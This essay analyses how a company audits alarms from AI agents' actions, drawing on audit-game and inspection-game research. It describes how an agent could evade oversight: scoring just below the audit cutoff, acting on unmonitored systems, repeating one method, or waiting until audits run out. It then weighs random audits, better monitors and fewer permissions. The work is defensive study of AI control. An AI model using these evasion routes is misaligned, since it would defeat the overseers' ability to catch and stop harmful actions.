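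The last column of the table uses the same figures but a different rule, under which nobody acts on an alarm unless an analyst has reviewed it.

| Share of alarms reviewed | Attacks detected | Harmless events acted on | Attacks detected if unreviewed alarms are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% | 11% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% | 22% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% | 89% |

In the original model, detection falls as review increases. The model counts every unreviewed alarm as an attack stopped, so an analyst can only reduce detection, by wrongly clearing a real attack. If unreviewed alarms instead trigger no action, detection rises steeply with analyst capacity. Whether more review catches more attacks therefore depends on what the protocol does with unreviewed alarms, for example whether it automatically holds the agent.

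Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on this rule. They also conclude that the best amount of review is between none and all, which their equations don't seem to support. Detections and false alarms both change linearly with the amount of review, so for almost any weights given to them, the best choice is to review either nothing or everything. For an intermediate amount to be best, the model would need to include something it leaves out, such as reviewer fatigue.

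The data are synthetic, the detectors make mistakes independently, and the analysts pick alarms at random. The model is useful for showing how much depends on the default, but its percentages don't describe any real security team.

### One attempt and several

With 480 audits, the chance of catching one attack is 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.53. If an agent makes three independent attempts, the company misses all of them with probability 0.47³, or about 0.11, and catches at least one with probability 0.89. For k independent attempts and a chance p of catching each,

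chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The 0.89 is reassuring only if the company can survive the attempts it misses. An agent that kept attacking would succeed an average of 0.9 times before being caught. This may be tolerable if each attempt does little damage, because one catch can be enough for the company to withdraw the model. If a single success would publish the company's own model or destroy a customer's only database, the relevant figure is 0.53.

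A larger budget can't ensure that a single irreversible attack is caught. Even if the team audited every action, two human tiers that each recognise 90% of attacks would catch only 81%. If an attacker makes three attempts, a 63% chance of catching each one is enough to give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The 0.89 also assumes that missing one attempt makes the company no more likely to miss the next. An agent that repeats the same method will probably get a similar score each time. Suppose that all three attempts land in the top 480 with probability 0.65, and otherwise all three land below it. The chance of catching at least one is then

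0.65 × (1 − 0.19³) ≈ 0.65

and a hundred attempts would not raise it. Reviewers may repeat their mistakes too. A generalist who dismissed an order of lab materials on Monday will probably dismiss a similar one on Tuesday, and may do so faster because it looks familiar.

Some attacks never raise a flag. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) used Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, to scan recordings of eight kinds of attack. One kind raised no alerts, so they left it out of their experiment. In a real network, people auditing Suricata's alerts would miss that attack however often it happened.

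Unmonitored activity lowers every figure further. If a fifth of dangerous actions happen on unmonitored systems, the chance of catching a given action falls from 0.53 to 0.42, and the chance of catching at least one of three independent attempts falls from 0.89 to 0.81. An agent that can choose where to act could bring both to zero by acting only on unmonitored systems. AI companies don't seem to publish how much of their agents' activity goes unmonitored, though OpenAI's July incident showed that some does.

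### An agent that stays below the cutoff

So far the catch rate has been an average over attacks chosen without regard to the auditing. An agent that knows roughly where the cutoff lies can choose an attack that scores just below it, which reduces the chance of an audit from 65% to zero. The agent doesn't need to see the scores, because it could estimate the cutoff from which earlier actions drew a response.

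Tong and colleagues tested different rules against such an attacker. In their main simulation, the defender could investigate 1,000 alerts every half hour, while normal traffic produced about 92,000 false ones. The attacker knew the defender's rule, which alerts were waiting and what the defender had investigated before. The rules included following Suricata's built-in priorities, dividing effort equally among the types of alert, and using a partly random policy that a learning algorithm had trained against a simulated attacker that kept adapting to it.

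The learned policy did 50% better than equal division, and the fixed priorities did worst. A fixed order can miss an attack whose alerts are not top priority. One top-priority type alone produced about 44,100 false alerts in each period, while a brute-force attack, which tries many passwords, raised 1,230 alerts, all of them second priority. A defender who worked down the priorities would use up all 1,000 investigations before reaching any of the attack's alerts. Dividing the investigations equally among the seven types would send about 143 to the type that the attack triggers, and at least one of the alerts investigated would almost certainly be part of the attack.

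Tong and colleagues also found that the learned policy did only about 5% worse when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources, and that it still beat the alternatives against attackers who didn't adapt. However, the defender knew all seven kinds of attack in advance. An AI agent may invent an attack that isn't on the list, so the 50% figure shouldn't be applied to flagged agents.

The generalists could use a simple version of the same idea by auditing the top 400 flags and 80 more picked at random from the other 604. An agent that stays just below the cutoff would then have a 13% chance of being audited, and the two tiers would catch it about 11% of the time. On the invented curve, the chance of catching an attack by an agent that ignores the cutoff falls only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51. This looks like a very good trade if the company has any reason to think its agents adapt.

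Schlenker and colleagues also model differences between analysts, who vary in how fast they work and which attacks they recognise. The defender chooses the probability of assigning each category of alert to each analyst. The attacker knows these probabilities and chooses which system to attack, and how, to do the most damage.

The scenario was developed with US Air Force experts, but the tests used randomly generated games in which the defender lost between 1 and 10 points if an attack went undetected. With four types of alert, the average loss was 7.52 points under the proposed method, 9.09 when analysts took the highest-priority alerts from the most critical systems first, and 9.65 when they chose at random. Since random choice did worst, the method's benefit came from choosing the probabilities well. Even this method left a large loss, because assigning alerts better doesn't give analysts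 more time.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) studies a defender who investigates alerts type by type until a fixed budget runs out. The defender can choose the order of types at random, and the attacker knows the probability of each order. Finding the best probabilities becomes impractically slow as the number of alert types grows, so the paper presents a faster approximate method. With seven types, this method took under 17 seconds instead of more than nine minutes, and kept the defender's losses close to the optimum.

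Another test of the method used a week of access logs from a hospital, where staff might look at patients' records without a good reason. The full logs produced 863,989 alerts in five working days, but the test covered only three departments and 12 patients so that the exact solution could be computed for comparison. The approximate method again came very close to the exact solution. This supports the algorithm, but the test didn't compare it with a simple rule such as auditing the highest-scoring alerts first, so it doesn't show how much a hospital would gain.

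### Random audits as a floor

Picking at random among the flags does nothing about an agent that never raises one. Random audits of all actions, which an earlier section used to measure misses, also guarantee a minimum chance of an audit. If reviewers examine 1% of actions at random, every action has a 1% chance of selection whatever its score. After n attempts, the chance that reviewers have audited at least one is

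1 − 0.99^n

The chance of catching at least one attack reaches one half at 69 attempts, or at 86 if the two tiers together recognise 81% of the attacks they see.

The floor holds only if the agent can't predict which actions will be selected and the list includes everything the agent does. An attack with many steps gives reviewers many chances to catch it, but only if a single step is enough to reveal it.

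Auditing 1% of the running example's actions would take 10,000 audits a week, about 21 times what the generalists can do. If they spent all 480 of their audits on actions chosen at random, an agent would have to attempt 1,444 attacks before they had an even chance of auditing one. If they set aside only 48 audits for random checks, it would have to attempt more than 14,000.

The floor becomes useful when it covers a small group of actions. Suppose only 2,000 actions a week could do irreversible harm, such as deleting backups or changing who has access to a server. If the 48 random audits are spread over those, each action has a 2.4% chance of being audited, and an attacker who attempts 29 of them has about an even chance of having at least one audited. But a single action can be enough to do irreversible harm, and 2.4% is a very low chance of auditing it.

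### When an attack does not pay

A small chance of being caught may be enough to deter an attacker who would lose a great deal. Game theorists study this question using inspection games. The field grew out of arms control work in the 1960s, and much of it concerns inspectors who must use limited inspections strategically (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995).

Let G be what the attacker gains if nobody catches the attack, L what the attacker loses if someone does, and c the chance that someone does. On average the attack is worth (1 − c)G − cL, and doing nothing is worth zero. The attack therefore does not pay when

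c > G ÷ (G + L)

The chance has to exceed 50% if the loss equals the gain, but 10% is enough if the loss is nine times the gain. The table applies the condition to the running example.

| How the company audits | Chance of catching the attack | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 480 flags, attacker ignores the cutoff | 53% | 0.9 times the gain |
| Top 400 and 80 random flags, attacker stays below the cutoff | 11% | 8 times the gain |
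| Random 1% of all actions | 0.81% | 122 times the gain |
| All 480 audits at random among all actions | 0.039% | 2,571 times the gain |
| Top 480 flags, attacker stays below the cutoff | 0% | No loss is enough |

False accusations raise the catch rate needed to deter attacks, because good behaviour then risks punishment too. If the company wrongly punishes harmless behaviour with probability a, the chance of catching an attack, c, must exceed (G + aL) ÷ (G + L). With a loss nine times the gain and a 5% rate of wrongful punishment, that threshold is 14.5% instead of 10%. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) also considers both false alarms and missed violations when looking for good inspection procedures.

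#### Dividing audits between targets

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies an attacker who can choose among several targets, such as a hospital employee who could look up any patient's record. The auditor can check only one target and chooses the probability of checking each. The auditor also sets the punishment, but harsh penalties can hurt the auditor's own organization by creating a fearful workplace. The attacker learns the probabilities and the punishment before choosing a target.

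An invented example shows how dividing audits between targets affects what an agent can gain by attacking. The agent gains 9 units from an undetected attack on customer data or 3 from one on a test file, and loses 3 if caught. The auditor can check only one target but always catches an attack there. If the auditor always checks the customer data, the agent attacks the test file and gains 3. If the auditor checks each target half the time, the agent attacks the customer data and still gains 3 on average. If the auditor checks the customer data two-thirds of the time and the test file one-third, the agent gains an average of only 1 from attacking either target.

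If the loss rises above about 5.2 units, one audit is enough to make both attacks unprofitable. In general, the number of audits has to exceed the sum of G ÷ (G + L) over all targets. Each new target that an agent could profitably attack therefore increases the number of audits needed for deterrence, even if no agent ever attacks it.

Blocki and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that finds, in a reasonable time, a combination of audits and punishment as close to the best as desired. They don't test whether real people or machines respond to the audits and punishment. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows for several auditors who can each check only some of the targets, such as a biologist and an intrusion analyst, and lets the punishment vary by target.

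#### Committing to an audit rate

Deterrence depends on the auditor keeping to the announced rate. Spengler, of the University of York, describes Tsebelis's finding that when inspectors instead respond to how much crime there is, raising the penalty doesn't reduce crime. Roughly, if a harsher penalty reduced violations, inspectors would find less and inspect less, until violations became worthwhile again.

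*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports a different result for an auditor who commits to an audit policy in advance. The attackers are people who might misreport their circumstances to obtain a benefit or a loan. The model assumes they settle on whichever stable pattern of behaviour is worst for the auditor, but even then a higher penalty never makes the auditor worse off. Under some further assumptions, adjusting the audit rates after seeing the reports is no better than fixing them beforehand. A company that cut its random audits after a quiet year would lose the benefit of commitment.

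The timing of audits also has to be hard to predict. In von Stengel's (2014) game, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. In the published version, *Recursive inspection games* (2016), the inspector can commit to a random schedule, and the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. An agent that knew the generalists had used up their 480 audits by Thursday could wait until Friday to attack. The team should therefore reserve some audits for each day and keep secret how many remain.

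### If an AI does not fear penalties

This assumes the attacker minds losing something. People can lose money, a job or their freedom, but it isn't clear what an AI agent loses when a company shuts it down or retrains it. If L is zero, G ÷ (G + L) equals one, and no audit rate deters the attack. An agent might also misjudge the audit rate, or act on a habit from training without weighing the consequences.

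I find no answer to this objection in the game theory, which takes the attacker's preferences as given.

Catching attacks is still worthwhile when the attacker faces no penalty, as in Laszka and colleagues' model. An attack in that model gains the attacker nothing if investigators reach one of its alerts in time. Audits therefore limit the damage by stopping attacks, and choosing their order at random still helps because the attacker prefers attacks whose alerts investigators seldom open.

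Against an agent like this, the company still has the 53% chance of catching an attack that ignores the cutoff, and lower chances of catching attacks that avoid it. Catching an attack lets the company stop the agent and examine the model. But when the attack is complete and can't be undone, auditing it achieves much less than it would with a person, because the prospect of an audit did nothing to prevent the attack.

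Being caught would end an agent's later opportunities, so L could be large for an agent with a long-term aim, even if it doesn't mind punishment. The company can't reliably measure this effect, so it would be unwise to lower the audit rate because of it. Penalties can still influence the people who instruct agents.

### More audits, a better watchdog or fewer permissions

Opening the remaining 524 flags would take 131 more generalist hours a week, which would cost about $7,900 at an invented rate of $60 an hour. The generalists would pass on about 52 more cases, which would take 105 specialist hours and cost about $11,800 at the median security analyst's rate. The total is about $1 million a year, more than half of it for specialists, and the company could spend that money on something other than audits.

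The table compares this with two other improvements. One is a watchdog that raises half as many false alarms at every threshold, so 480 audits reach about as far down the ranking as 960 do now. The other is a set of restrictions that makes 30% of the dangerous actions impossible.

| Option | Dangerous actions per week | Chance of catching each | Missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement | 5 | 0.53 | 2.4 |
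| Audit every flag | 5 | 0.65 | 1.8 |
| Halve the false alarms | 5 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| Remove some permissions | 3.5 | 0.53 | 1.7 |

Only the first improvement has a known cost here. If $1 million is enough to halve the watchdog's false alarms, the company gets almost the same result as it would by auditing every flag, without having to find more specialists. The better watchdog also keeps its advantage as the number of agents grows, while the number of reviewers would have to grow in proportion. But its gains may disappear when the company changes its agents or an agent learns to evade the watchdog, so some of the money would have to go to testing.

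Removing permissions beats auditing every flag if it prevents more than about 26% of the dangerous actions. Of these options, only removing permissions works on a single irreversible act, such as deleting backups, without anyone having to recognise it. It doesn't depend on the agent fearing a penalty, and it also works on unmonitored systems if the restriction applies there.

The 30% assumption is optimistic if agents adapt, because an agent that loses one route may find another. Restrictions can also fail, as when a misconfiguration left internet access open during Anthropic's exercises. Their main drawback is that they prevent agents from doing some useful work, a loss that doesn't appear in a security budget. Blocki and colleagues note that their model can represent spending on prevention as well as detection, but there seem to be no measurements of this trade-off for AI agents.

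The company can start by requiring human approval for actions that agents rarely need for legitimate work. If only 20 of the million weekly actions delete a backup, the generalists could review them all in five hours, at 15 minutes each. If agents delete 20,000 temporary files a week, reviewing each deletion would take 5,000 hours, so a better watchdog or a backup copy would make much more sense.
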